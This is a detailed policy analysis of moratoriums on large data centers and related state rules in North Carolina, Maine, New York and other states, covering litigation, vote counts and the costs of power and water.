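Durham County set its moratorium to end on the same date as the city of Durham's, according to Michaels and Chen (2026) in *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*. Matching the dates makes sense because county moratoriums generally cover only unincorporated land, and a developer shut out by the county could otherwise look for a site inside the city limits. WFAE (2026), a public radio station, listed other pauses in the region that will expire between December 2026 and April 2027, so developers will face different end dates in almost every jurisdiction.

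Davie County's commissioners approved a one-year moratorium on data centers in July after residents raised environmental and health concerns (Laissle, 2026, *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium*). Chowan County's commissioners also approved a one-year moratorium but were more divided. Supporters cited the environment, infrastructure and emergency services, while opponents questioned its length and raised the risk of a lawsuit (Layton, 2026, *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*).

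Outside North Carolina, Dane County, Wisconsin, considered an 18-month pause, while Memphis chose a short pause over a year-long one. In *Bans and Moratoriums*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends at least 180 days so that officials have time to notify and consult residents. Charlotte's original 150 days would have been shorter than that.

A longer pause brings more legal risk. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically oblige the government to compensate landowners. But it suggested that pauses of more than a year deserve special skepticism. The Charlotte and Cary pauses are longer than that, as is the 18-month pause Dane County considered. A short pause is also harder to challenge because it may expire before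 a judge rules.

### Rules that came out of pauses

Moratoriums are supposed to lead to better rules, but few have produced finished rules so far. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then permanently banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute. Hill County, Texas, replaced its moratorium after two weeks with a checklist for developers. In Buncombe County, North Carolina, planners proposed changes to the zoning text on data centers and cryptocurrency mining, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*, a dataset of the state's moratoriums.

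The law firm WilmerHale points out in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* that many governments rescind their moratoriums or let them lapse once they have permanent standards on matters such as siting, noise or water use. It advises developers that these standards may matter more than the moratorium. A data center delayed by a year can still run for decades, but one that can't meet a noise limit may have to move its cooling equipment or give up the site.

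A North Carolina county can pause data centers for a year and then find that it lacks the power to adopt the rule its residents wanted. State law bars local governments from "down-zoning" property without the owners' written consent, and down-zoning includes cutting the list of uses that a zoning district permits. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Local Gov. Development Regulations Omnibus* (2025), a bill to amend the rule, reprints it. If a county ends its pause by removing data centers from the permitted uses on industrial land, the owners could object that they never consented. New standards for noise or water may be safer. It is less clear whether replacing by-right approval with a special permit counts as down-zoning.

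### Why developers sue, and who has won

The most detailed challenge comes from Chatham County, where Eco TIP West planned a 750 MW data center, including cryptocurrency mining, on an industrial site of more than 400 acres. In September 2025, the utility Duke Energy told Eco TIP that it needed the county to confirm that the zoning allowed the project. On October 29, Eco TIP's lawyer warned the county that the project would lose its place in the queue for power without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued a zoning permit that day and confirmed the next day that its code allowed data processing on the site by right.

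On January 20, 2026, the county commissioners added a moratorium to their agenda at the start of a meeting and called a hearing for February 11. Their chair, Amanda Robertson, said the county needed protection "before such a thing may come our way". At the hearing, twelve people spoke for the moratorium and four, including Eco TIP's manager and lawyer, spoke against it, and the commissioners adopted it unanimously. In its findings, the county cited water and electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions, pollution, electronic waste and noise, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*.

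Eco TIP sued on April 23. Its complaint gives only one side of the story, but it covers most of the arguments a developer is likely to make under North Carolina law:

- **Vested rights.** Eco TIP says it spent more than $11 million in reliance on county and state approvals. It began spending in 2022, well before the October 2025 zoning permit, so it also points to earlier permits.
- **Missing reasons.** The ordinance dealt with the required discussion of alternatives in one sentence: "The County has looked at alternative solutions to a moratorium but found none."
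- **Excessive length.** A county planner allowed four months for study and six to eight for changing the zoning text. Eco TIP says the county could make the change in under 90 days.
- **Down-zoning.** Eco TIP argues that the county adopted the pause so that it could remove data centers from the uses allowed by right, without the owner's consent.
- **Due process.** Eco TIP claims damages under federal civil rights law for the loss of its property rights.

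The complaint about missing reasons looks strong under the statute's text, because the county named no alternative and so could not explain why one was inadequate. The complaint about length is weaker, because a county that knows little about data centers needs time to study them before drafting anything, and 90 days is only enough time for drafting and adoption.

In September a state judge exempted Eco TIP from the moratorium, as reported in Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Eco TIP had asked for an exemption as a fallback in case the moratorium was otherwise valid. Such a ruling most helps developers who can show a permit and a record of spending, and does little for those with only an idea and an option on land. The decision came about five months after Eco TIP sued, even though the statute requires courts to give these cases priority. At that pace, a developer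 who challenges a six-month moratorium might not win until it is about to expire.

Akers reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* that in October a federal judge largely dismissed the developer DC BLOX's suit against the city-county government of Nashville, Tennessee, over its moratorium. One reason, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, was that DC BLOX had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was asserting. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so DC BLOX may file again with a clearer claim. The decision does not establish that the moratorium is lawful.

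Two other disputes concern the powers of counties. Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning authority. So when Hill County adopted what appears to have been the state's first county moratorium, the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court for $100 million. The commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the pause. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county government, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that the pause had still been a success and that the checklist was easier to defend legally. WilmerHale reports that the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, and the court never ruled on whether the county had the power to pause construction.

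In California, Imperial County imposed its moratorium through an emergency ordinance, which requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The developer of what would be the state's largest data center argues that local opposition is not such a threat. At a July hearing, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm justified the moratorium. North Carolina's ordinary procedure doesn't require an emergency, so a moratorium there is easier to defend if the board is willing to hold a hearing first.

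Developers may also sue a county that delays their projects without adopting a moratorium. In Texas, the developers of two proposed campuses, Project Red and Project Yellow, claimed automatic approval because officials had missed a 30-day deadline. KTTZ (2026) reported that the judge rejected the claim after the defendants argued that the proposals were not the kind of "development plans" the deadline covers. The companies said they would appeal.

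Judges have issued few rulings, but the threat of a suit has already changed some votes. Laissle (2026) reported in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* that a proposed moratorium in Forsyth County, North Carolina, failed around the start of October after the county attorney raised concerns about legal challenges. A small county may drop a lawful pause because it can't afford to defend it. Legal fees of $100,000 are a significant expense for the county but a minor one for a developer planning to spend billions.

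### The case for a pause and the Brookings objection

The best argument for a moratorium is that zoning codes are out of date. Officials in several North Carolina communities told Carolina Public Press that their ordinances weren't equipped for modern data centers. A code written when data centers were rooms of telephone switches may put a 300 MW campus in the same use category. Without a moratorium, announcing stricter rules gives developers a reason to file under the old ones first, and their vested rights can last long after the new rules take effect.

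*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Turner Lee and West, Brookings, July 2026) argues that pausing construction is no replacement for holding companies accountable. The legal details support this argument, since a pause sets no limit on noise or water use and does not affect existing or approved data centers. When it expires, the old code applies again unless the government has written a new one.

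Local governments also have no authority over many of the residents' concerns, including electricity bills. A Chatham County planner suggested that the county might regulate a data center's power source, but Eco TIP replied that only Duke Energy and the state utilities commission have authority over electricity. Charlotte's plan for its moratorium extension includes working with the bodies that regulate what the city can't.

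The usual defense of moratoriums is that they give officials time to design oversight. In *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, the Georgetown Climate Center calls them "a blunt policy instrument" but stresses that their goals and features differ. North Carolina's statute ties moratoriums to oversight by requiring a work plan and an end date. A council that follows its plan is doing what Brookings wants, and the pause keeps the new rules from coming too late for the next project.

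Officials can draw on *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026), which gathers ideas from 17 public guides, including model zoning ordinances from Kentucky and Pennsylvania. One guide, from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, lists signs that an application is really for a data center, such as a vague description like "technology park" or unusually high demand for power and water. The list is useful where data centers are allowed by right, because staff could otherwise approve one without realizing it.

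The guides also make a very long pause harder to justify, because a county has to explain why it needs a year or more to adapt existing model rules. It may have good reasons, such as needing to measure its own water supply, test noise limits or hear from residents who distrust an ordinance copied from elsewhere. But a county that has done none of this by the middle of its pause is probably using the pause to keep data centers out. The Brookings objection applies most strongly to that kind of moratorium and only weakly to one that ends on time with enforceable rules.

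Business groups object to the uncertainty that moratoriums create. Gary Salamido, president of the North Carolina Chamber, told the Carolina Journal that uncertainty can harm a community even if a moratorium doesn't immediately block a project. This seems especially true of extensions. A developer can plan around a pause that ends on a known date, but after Charlotte extended its 150-day moratorium to a possible 497 days, developers have less reason to trust the next date a council gives them.

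A local pause can also move a data center without preventing it. The AI Now Institute supports moratoriums but acknowledges in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* that they may push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. Memphis residents may escape the noise, but they can breathe the same air as their neighbors and may share a power grid with them. They also lose any say over the permits, since a city council has no authority in the next state.

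## Statewide pauses

A developer shut out of one county can often look for land in the next, but a statewide pause forces it to look in another state. A statewide pause also prevents towns that want a data center from approving one, and Maine's attempt failed for that reason.

A state can impose a pause in several ways. A statute can stop both towns and state agencies from granting approvals, but it has to pass both chambers and survive any veto. A governor can act faster by telling a state agency to withhold permits, though this doesn't affect approvals from other bodies. A state can also stop new data centers from connecting to the grid, which leaves construction legal but makes it pointless for most developers.

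### Maine's LD 307

Representative Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport, sponsored LD 307. The amended bill would have barred every municipality, state agency and quasi-independent state body from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers with a load of 20 MW or more, according to the Maine House Democrats. The halt would have lasted until November 1, 2027. A 13-member council would have studied where data centers should go and reported by February 1, 2027, according to the veto letter from the Maine Governor's Office (2026). Legislators would then have had nine months to turn its findings into law before the halt ended.

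LD 307's threshold was low enough to affect fairly modest projects. *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*, in The County, describes one planned for a warehouse on a former Air Force base. The building had 2 MW of power, and the developer had an agreement with the utility for another 24 MW. Under the bill, the developer would have had to shrink the project or wait.

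In April 2026 the Maine House passed a moratorium on data centers 79 to 62, and the Senate passed it 21 to 13, the Sun Journal reported. No state legislature had approved one before. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24 because it made no exception for a $550 million data center at the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay.

*Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, from the Maine Governor's Office, gives Mills's reasons. The mill accounted for an estimated 22% of Jay's tax base when it closed in 2023, and earlier attempts to redevelop the site had failed. The town had worked on the data center for two years. The project was under contract, had several of its permits, and was expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Its developers also planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which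 Mills said would avoid the harms that worried the legislature.

The moratorium did threaten the project. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed* quotes Tony McDonald, a principal in the company that owns the site, telling the town's select board in March that "the moratorium would kill this project". The project may not have been as harmless as Mills suggested, since the job figures and the promise to protect ratepayers came from people who wanted it built. But Jay had a good claim to an exception. Supporters of local control usually defend a town's right to refuse a data center, but the same principle supports a town's right to accept one, which LD 307 would have denied Jay.

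The House failed to override the veto on April 29, voting 72 to 65. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) shows that supporters needed 92 votes, two-thirds of those cast. Thirteen members did not vote, but the override would have failed even with their support. Most Democrats voted to override their own governor, while most Republicans voted to sustain the veto, according to Industrial Info Resources. The bill had never had a two-thirds majority in either chamber, so its supporters needed either Mills's signature or a deal over Jay.

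Mills wrote that "a moratorium is appropriate" given the effects of massive data centers in other states, and that she would have signed the bill with an exemption for Jay. She also signed LD 713, which withdrew some state tax incentives. On the day the override failed, she created a 15-member council by executive order, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. The council must make its recommendations by January 29, 2027, three days before the deadline in LD 307. Maine therefore has a study but no pause, and developers can file applications while the council works.

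Marini took Mills's letter as a sign of support for a future pause and expected further attempts to regulate data centers in Maine. But Mills's second term ends in early January 2027, so the council's recommendations will go to her successor.

### New York's executive order

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, directing the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain permits for data centers that use or can use 50 MW or more. According to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), no governor had imposed a statewide moratorium before. The legislature had already passed a bill with a stricter moratorium, but Hochul's staff said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with lawmakers continued.

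The order covers "discretionary" permits, which DEC can refuse or attach conditions to after weighing a project's merits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the order may affect. The order doesn't cover approvals that DEC grants automatically to anyone who meets set criteria. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) gives the examples of registrations and coverage under an existing general permit for discharges to water. Projects that need nothing else from DEC "still have a clear path forward". A developer who needs a stormwater permit written for one site may therefore have to wait, while one who qualifies for the general permit can proceed.

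An application can also proceed if DEC declared it complete before July 14, but one that was still missing a document has to wait, no matter how long the developer had worked on it. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and it does not affect local permits.

Lysander's own six-month moratorium was due to expire in November, and the board could then have rezoned the land for a proposed 300 MW data center and approved the site plan. The state order would still have stopped the project if it needed, for example, a wetlands permit or a full air permit for its backup generators. The developer couldn't avoid the order by dividing the campus into six buildings of just under 50 MW, because the order counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites as one data center. Building them in six separate towns might work, but each would need its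 own land, grid connection and local approval.

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which regulates utilities, submits a final environmental study and a statement of its findings. The study must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and any disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must also hold a public hearing and take comments. Other agencies have separate assignments, including writing guidance for towns that negotiate benefits with developers and reviewing the rules on water withdrawals.

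Hochul said the pause would last "up to one year", as Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reported, and many accounts call it a one-year moratorium. But the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until the study is finished, which could well take 18 months, since the legislature's bill allows that long for a similar report. Hochul can also lift the pause at any time by revoking the order.

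By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to New York's grid, though they often file more requests than they expect to build. The state's existing market is small. The real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield counted 657 MW in operation across New York and New Jersey at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. New York's pause therefore mainly keeps a new industry from arriving.

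Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund told Inside Climate News that the order was a first step toward clear statewide rules. Mark McManus, president of a national union of plumbers and pipefitters, said the moratorium would only kill "good-paying union jobs". New Yorkers may lose some of that work for good if developers build elsewhere, and some may only be delayed. How much is lost rather than delayed will depend largely on how long the study takes.

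### The bill on its way to Hochul

The stricter bill is the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly). Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the Senate version on June 1, and both chambers passed the Assembly version on June 4, near the end of the session. Advocates had wanted a three-year halt. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

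The bill and the order differ in more than their thresholds:

| | Executive Order No. 62 | S10642/A11560 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What stops | DEC's discretionary permits | Every DEC permit, registration, license or other approval |
| Projects that may continue | Applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Projects under construction when the law takes effect; changes to and renewals of existing permits |
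| End of the pause | When the state finishes its study | One year after the law takes effect |
| Deadline for the study | None | 18 months after the bill becomes law |

DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the bill, which is true overall but not for every project. A developer who has a complete application but hasn't started building is exempt from the order's pause but would have to wait under the bill. A developer who has started building but has an incomplete application must wait under the order but would be exempt under the bill.

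The moratorium in the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) ends after 12 months, but DEC has 18 months to finish the environmental report. DEC could therefore issue permits for up to six months without the completed study that was supposed to guide them. The order avoids this problem by tying the end of the pause to the study, but this leaves developers without an end date.

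Most of the bill would outlast the moratorium. A developer would have to hold and pay for a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC issued a permit. By June 2030, utilities would have to put data centers of 20 MW or more in separate electricity and water rate classes that cover the full cost of serving them. New large data centers would also have to fund local improvements such as heat pumps, solar panels and drinking water systems.

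The bill would require data centers of 5 MW or more to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. To meet the 2030 requirement at full load, the 300 MW project would have to buy or generate as much renewable electricity as about 80,000 households use. The bill also sets wage rules for construction and requires American iron and steel.

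Opponents dislike different parts of the bill. In a memo, Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State attacked its "expansive and unworkable mandates", according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, objected only to the 12-month freeze and the loss of construction work. Hochul's order kept the freeze and left most of the mandates for later negotiation. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group, which supports the bill, described the order as "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents".

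On December 2, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was still making its way to the governor's desk. A six-month delay isn't unusual in New York. The governor's office calls for bills in batches, and Hochul has often left the controversial ones until late in the year, as Hughes (2026) explains in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. Hochul won re-election in November, and *Gov Hochul* (2026), by the environmental coalition NY Renews, has since urged her to sign the bill.

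Hochul may well refuse to sign the bill. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, the law firm Hodgson Russ called a veto by the end of the year likely because her order had already dealt with part of the problem. The firm wrote this in the summer, before the election and months of lobbying by the bill's supporters. Hochul could also sign the bill in return for a promise from legislative leaders to amend it in 2027, a common arrangement in New York.

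If the governor signs the bill unchanged in December 2026, the statutory moratorium will run until December 2027, about five months past the end of the one-year period she mentioned in July. The threshold would immediately fall to 20 MW, and she could no longer end the pause on her own. If she vetoes the bill, the order remains in force.

The vote counts make an override look more plausible than it was in Maine. In New York, it takes two-thirds of all members, or 100 in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. The bill passed the Assembly 102 to 39 and the Senate 44 to 16, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The roll call in PolicyRisk's *New York A 11560* (2026) has the Senate vote at 43 to 17, which would also be enough. But the legislature's two-year term ends with the year, so after a late December veto, supporters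 would probably have to start again with a new bill in January.

### Oregon, Texas and Virginia

Since a moratorium is a temporary halt on approvals or construction, a proposal doesn't count until someone with the power to stop projects adopts it, and a halt can count even if the state calls it something else. Three other states test the definition:

| State | What happened | Is it a statewide moratorium? |
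|---|---|---|
| Oregon | The governor asked the environmental regulator to pause permits | Yes in practice, if the regulator stops issuing them |
| Texas | The state halted new grid connections during an audit | Yes, but only on connections |
| Virginia | A state senator proposed a three-year halt | No |

**Oregon.** DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls Kotek's request a "de facto" moratorium. The label is fair if the regulator does as she asked, because a developer without a permit cannot proceed whether the governor ordered the delay or requested it. The request is less secure than New York's order because the regulator might decline, or a developer might persuade a court that the agency has to decide on its application. Kotek had earlier banned projects involving state land, but that ban is not a moratorium on the industry because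 it leaves private land available.

An effective pause in Oregon could affect more construction than New York's. The Portland area is one of the country's larger data center markets.

**Texas** halted new data center connections to the grid until an audit involving ERCOT, which operates the grid covering most of the state, is complete, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) dates this "moratorium" to August 3 but mentions it among measures that other states were considering or drafting. McGuireWoods' account is more direct and describes a halt already in effect.

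The Texas measure meets the definition because permission to connect to the grid is a kind of approval. Unlike New York's measure, it lets developers keep building, and a developer with a gas plant on the site may not need the grid at all. Few developers are in that position yet, since little of the on-site power announced nationally is running. The rest can finish a building but can't operate it as a data center without a grid connection.

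The Texas case also shows how much more power a state has than its counties. Hill County gave up its pause after a developer challenged its authority to adopt one, but the state could delay projects in every county on the ERCOT grid without regulating land use.

**Virginia's** three-year pause, which DCD reported on October 15, is only a proposal, and developers there can still file applications. If it passed, it would matter far more than the others because Virginia has about 17 times as much data center capacity in operation as New York and New Jersey combined. Three years is also a long time in this industry. Advocates in New York asked for a three-year pause too, but got one year.

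### How many states, and why so few bills passed

By August 2026, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states, according to McGuireWoods. Two of them, Maine's and New York's, passed both chambers, but none of the bills had become law by early December.

Other totals from the same year differ, mostly because of their dates and definitions. *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026) counted nine states with proposed statewide moratoriums in mid-May. In June, Newsday reported, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, that 14 states besides New York were considering a pause, for a total of 15. Broadband Breakfast's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* counted "at least a dozen more" besides New York and Maine, or at least 14 in total.

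In July, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) cited the same national conference in reporting that 14 legislatures had bills "restricting" new data centers. "Restricting" is broader than halting, and the number may have been carried over from the June figure, which left out New York. Inside Climate News reported "about a dozen" and included bans. The best summary is at least 15 legislatures by August. Virginia could be a sixteenth if the August count did not already include it.

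Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026) mentions more than 300 bills, but these cover every aspect of data centers, including taxes, water and electricity rates, not just statewide pauses.

The tally includes proposals that reached different stages, so it shows little about how close each state came to a pause. In Minnesota, Senator Jen McEwen proposed halting local permits until the state's utility regulator reported on the effects of data centers. McEwen said that requests for a hearing were denied, and a bill without a hearing rarely gets a vote. In Pennsylvania, Senator Katie Muth announced a three-year moratorium in February but had not introduced a bill by mid-May. Oklahoma's three-year bill, SB 1488, was still under consideration then.

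Opposition from building trades unions probably hurt these bills more than opposition from business groups. Democrats supplied most of the votes for a pause in Maine, and many Democratic legislators rely on union support. Under a moratorium, they would give up construction jobs immediately in return for rules that don't exist yet. Places like Jay create a similar problem because a statewide bill needs votes from legislators whose constituents may want the investment. Exemptions can win those votes, but each one makes it harder to justify delaying the next project.

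Legislators also have easier ways to respond to angry voters. According to McGuireWoods, states enacted more than 40 of the about 200 data center bills introduced in 2025. A bill that makes data centers pay for their own power lets a legislator side with ratepayers without voting against construction. Pennsylvania never adopted Muth's moratorium, but it enacted a law that requires data centers to fund their own energy infrastructure and get local consent before receiving state permits.

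## State limits on power and water use, and rules on who pays

States that reject a pause on data centers can still let developers build only if they meet certain conditions. Resource limits restrict how much power or water a data center may use, or require the developer to install specific equipment. Cost rules leave the design to the developer but determine who pays for the power plants, lines and pipes the data center needs.

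The choice between limiting use and setting rules on who pays matters because money solves some of these problems and not others. If a town's wells can spare only 200,000 gallons a day, charging a developer full price for 700,000 will not supply the other 500,000. But a utility can often use a developer's money to build a power plant. Cost rules are also easier for the industry to accept, since the signers of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge have already promised to pay for their own power, though the pledge contains no commitment on water.

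### How HB 1063 would work

North Carolina's HB 1063 combines resource limits with cost rules. Representative Lindsey Prather, a Buncombe County Democrat, filed it in April 2026 with three other sponsors. According to The Smoky Mountain News' *Data center bill targets rates, water, incentives*, a 12-month moratorium in the town of Canton inspired the bill, but Prather does not oppose data centers as such and expects companies to keep coming to the state.

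The North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer and Resource Protection Act* (2026), the text of HB 1063, defines a large data center as one with a projected peak demand of at least 40 MW or projected water consumption above one billion liters a year. Splitting a campus into smaller companies or parcels would not help a developer, because facilities that share an owner or operate together count as one. The 300 MW project on farmland would go through these steps:

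1. Before construction, the developer tells the state utilities commission, the Department of Environmental Quality and the local government how much power and water the project will use, how it will cool its servers and what clean generation it will have on site.
2. The developer applies to the commission for a certificate of operation, which it needs before it can start building. The fee is $250.
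3. The commission hears from interested parties and decides whether the developer is financially able to run the site and meets the bill's conditions on clean generation, water and rates.
4. The on-site generation starts running no later than the data center does.
5. Every year, the operator reports how much electricity and water the data center used, how much power it generated and how efficiently it cooled its servers. The commission puts the reports on its website.

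The certificate is the bill's most powerful tool. Under the bill, the commission "may" issue one, so it could probably refuse a project even if the local government had approved it. It could also suspend or revoke a certificate if the operator broke the rules, so the conditions would remain enforceable after construction. A developer who had started construction before the bill took effect would still need a certificate to begin operating and might argue that the requirement violates its vested rights.

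The first step applies to every new data center, so a hospital putting up a small server building would have to file the same disclosure as the developer of a 300 MW campus.

### What 75 MW of on-site power would supply

HB 1063 would require a large data center to have enough on-site clean generation to offset at least 25% of its projected peak demand, or 75 MW for the 300 MW project. The generator would have to connect directly to the data center, and the developer could not count renewable energy credits or a contract with a distant solar farm.

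Solar panels with a capacity of 75 MW would supply much less than a quarter of the data center's electricity. That capacity is their maximum output. They produce nothing at night and less than the maximum for most of the day, so a US solar farm averages roughly a quarter of its capacity over a year, while a data center can run close to full load around the clock.

- Solar output: 75 MW × 8,760 hours × 25% = about 164,000 megawatt-hours a year
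- Data center use at full load: 300 MW × 8,760 hours = about 2,628,000 megawatt-hours a year
- Share from solar: about 6%

If the data center averaged 80% of its full load, the share would rise to about 8%. New York's pending bill would require far more clean energy because it sets the requirement as a share of the electricity used, starting at a third in 2030.

At a typical five to ten acres per megawatt, the 75 MW of panels would also need 375 to 750 acres, while the whole project covers 120. The bill requires a direct connection but not a shared property, so the developer could lease neighboring fields. Residents who object to losing farmland might then lose several times as much to the panels as to the data center.

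Nuclear power counts as clean energy under North Carolina law, and a 75 MW reactor running 90% of the time would supply about 22% of the electricity. But small reactors are probably years from commercial service in the US, and the generator has to be ready when the data center opens.

The bill also does not specify how to measure the 75 MW. Duke Energy, the state's dominant utility, often sees its highest demand on cold winter mornings, when solar panels produce little. If the commission counted only the power available at those hours, the developer would need batteries or many more panels. The commission could also raise the 25% requirement, or waive it if meeting it is "technologically infeasible" and the developer pays for an equivalent way to relieve the grid. High cost or a shortage of land would not clearly count as infeasible.

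Prather told The Smoky Mountain News that the aim was to ensure early on that some of the energy is clean. Requiring generation on site guarantees that the developer builds something new, whereas a credit may come from an existing solar farm. But a large solar farm on cheap land elsewhere could produce more clean power for the same money, and HB 1063 wouldn't count it. Building off site is also difficult in North Carolina. Canary Media's *North Carolina utility regulators punt on clean transition tariff* reports that the commission again delayed a special rate that would let technology companies build their own renewables.

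### Water and cooling

HB 1063's water threshold of one billion liters a year, about 264 million gallons or 724,000 gallons a day, would rarely determine whether the bill covers a data center. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a data center that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour it used. A 40 MW site running constantly would evaporate about 525 million liters a year, roughly half the threshold. A site would have to reach about 76 MW before its water use alone brought it under the bill, and its power demand would already have done so at a smaller size.

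The limits on cooling matter more. HB 1063 directs the Department of Environmental Quality to require closed-loop or reclaimed water systems "to the maximum extent practicable" and to ban evaporation as a primary method of removing heat. The ban has the larger effect. A closed loop carries heat away from the chips using little water, but the heat still has to leave the building, and the loop can pass it to a cooling tower that evaporates water. Under the ban, the developer would mostly have to use fans and chillers, which need more electricity.

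Data centers would still use some water under HB 1063. Amy Adams of the Southeast Climate & Energy Network, a former state environmental official, told Inside Climate News that operators still have to flush closed loops and that the coolant contains chemicals. Adams wants a ban on using drinking water and numerical caps on withdrawals, consumption and discharges. The bill has no such caps, so a data center could meet its cooling standard and still request more water than a small town can spare.

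Nationally, data centers use little water on site. A 2024 Lawrence Berkeley report estimated that they directly consumed about 66 billion liters in 2023. That is about 48 million gallons a day, equal to roughly 0.1% of the 39 billion or so gallons that US public water systems withdraw daily. The report also estimated that generating the data centers' electricity consumed about 12 times as much water as they used directly. A ban on evaporative cooling can therefore save water in the town but increase water use at a power plant elsewhere.

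In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city disclosed this only after a long legal fight with The Oregonian newspaper, which had requested the records. At the 2023 national average of roughly 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, a 300 MW data center at full load would use about a billion liters a year. One with evaporative cooling in a hot climate could use several times as much, and one with dry cooling could use almost none. Residents could learn which kind of data center they had from HB 1063's annual reports.

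### Who pays for new power

A data center can shift costs to other customers even if it stays open and pays every bill. Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year at a total cost of $1 billion, or $100 per megawatt-hour. A new data center buys another 2.5 million, and the utility spends $350 million a year on the plants, lines and fuel to supply it, or $140 per megawatt-hour.

If the utility charges everyone the same average price, it must recover $1.35 billion from 12.5 million megawatt-hours, so the price rises to $108 per megawatt-hour. The data center pays $270 million, and the other customers cover the remaining $80 million. A household that uses 10.6 megawatt-hours a year pays about $85 more.

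If the utility instead has spare plants and lines, and serving the data center costs only $150 million a year, the average price falls to $92 and the same household saves about $85. Supporters of data centers have this case in mind when they argue that large customers spread a utility's fixed costs over more sales. A data center therefore raises other people's bills if the power it needs costs more than what the utility already charges, and lowers them if it costs less.

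HB 1063 would make a large data center pay its full marginal cost, meaning all the extra expense of serving it. In the first case, the data center would pay $350 million and other customers would pay no more than before. In the second case, a rate set exactly at marginal cost would also leave other customers' costs unchanged, so they would lose the $80 million saving. The commission could avoid this by setting a somewhat higher rate, since the bill requires data centers to cover their costs but doesn't forbid charging them more.

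The commission would also have to protect other customers from stranded costs, the expense of equipment built for a data center that closes or uses less power than it asked for. If the standard rate for large data centers was too low for a particular project, the utility would have to negotiate a special contract. From 2029, a utility could serve a large data center only under a rate or contract that the commission had approved under the bill. On a plain reading, this rule would cover data centers already in operation.

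It is hard to determine which costs a data center causes. McLaughlin (2026), in *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*, reports that Duke attributes its need for new plants and lines to data centers, advanced manufacturing and population growth together. If Duke builds one gas plant to serve all three, there is no single correct way to divide the cost. A data center's extra demand may also raise the price of the gas Duke burns to serve all its customers. HB 1063 requires that other customers be "held harmless" but leaves the accounting to the commission.

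### Have data centers raised bills?

The evidence differs by region and period, as the two cases above suggest. The best evidence against a general increase in prices is a 2025 analysis by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle. It found that states where electricity demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have lower average retail prices, probably because utilities spread fixed costs over more sales. But the analysis covered all growth in demand, not just data centers. Most of the period also came before the largest AI projects, and utilities that had spare capacity in 2019 may not have any left.

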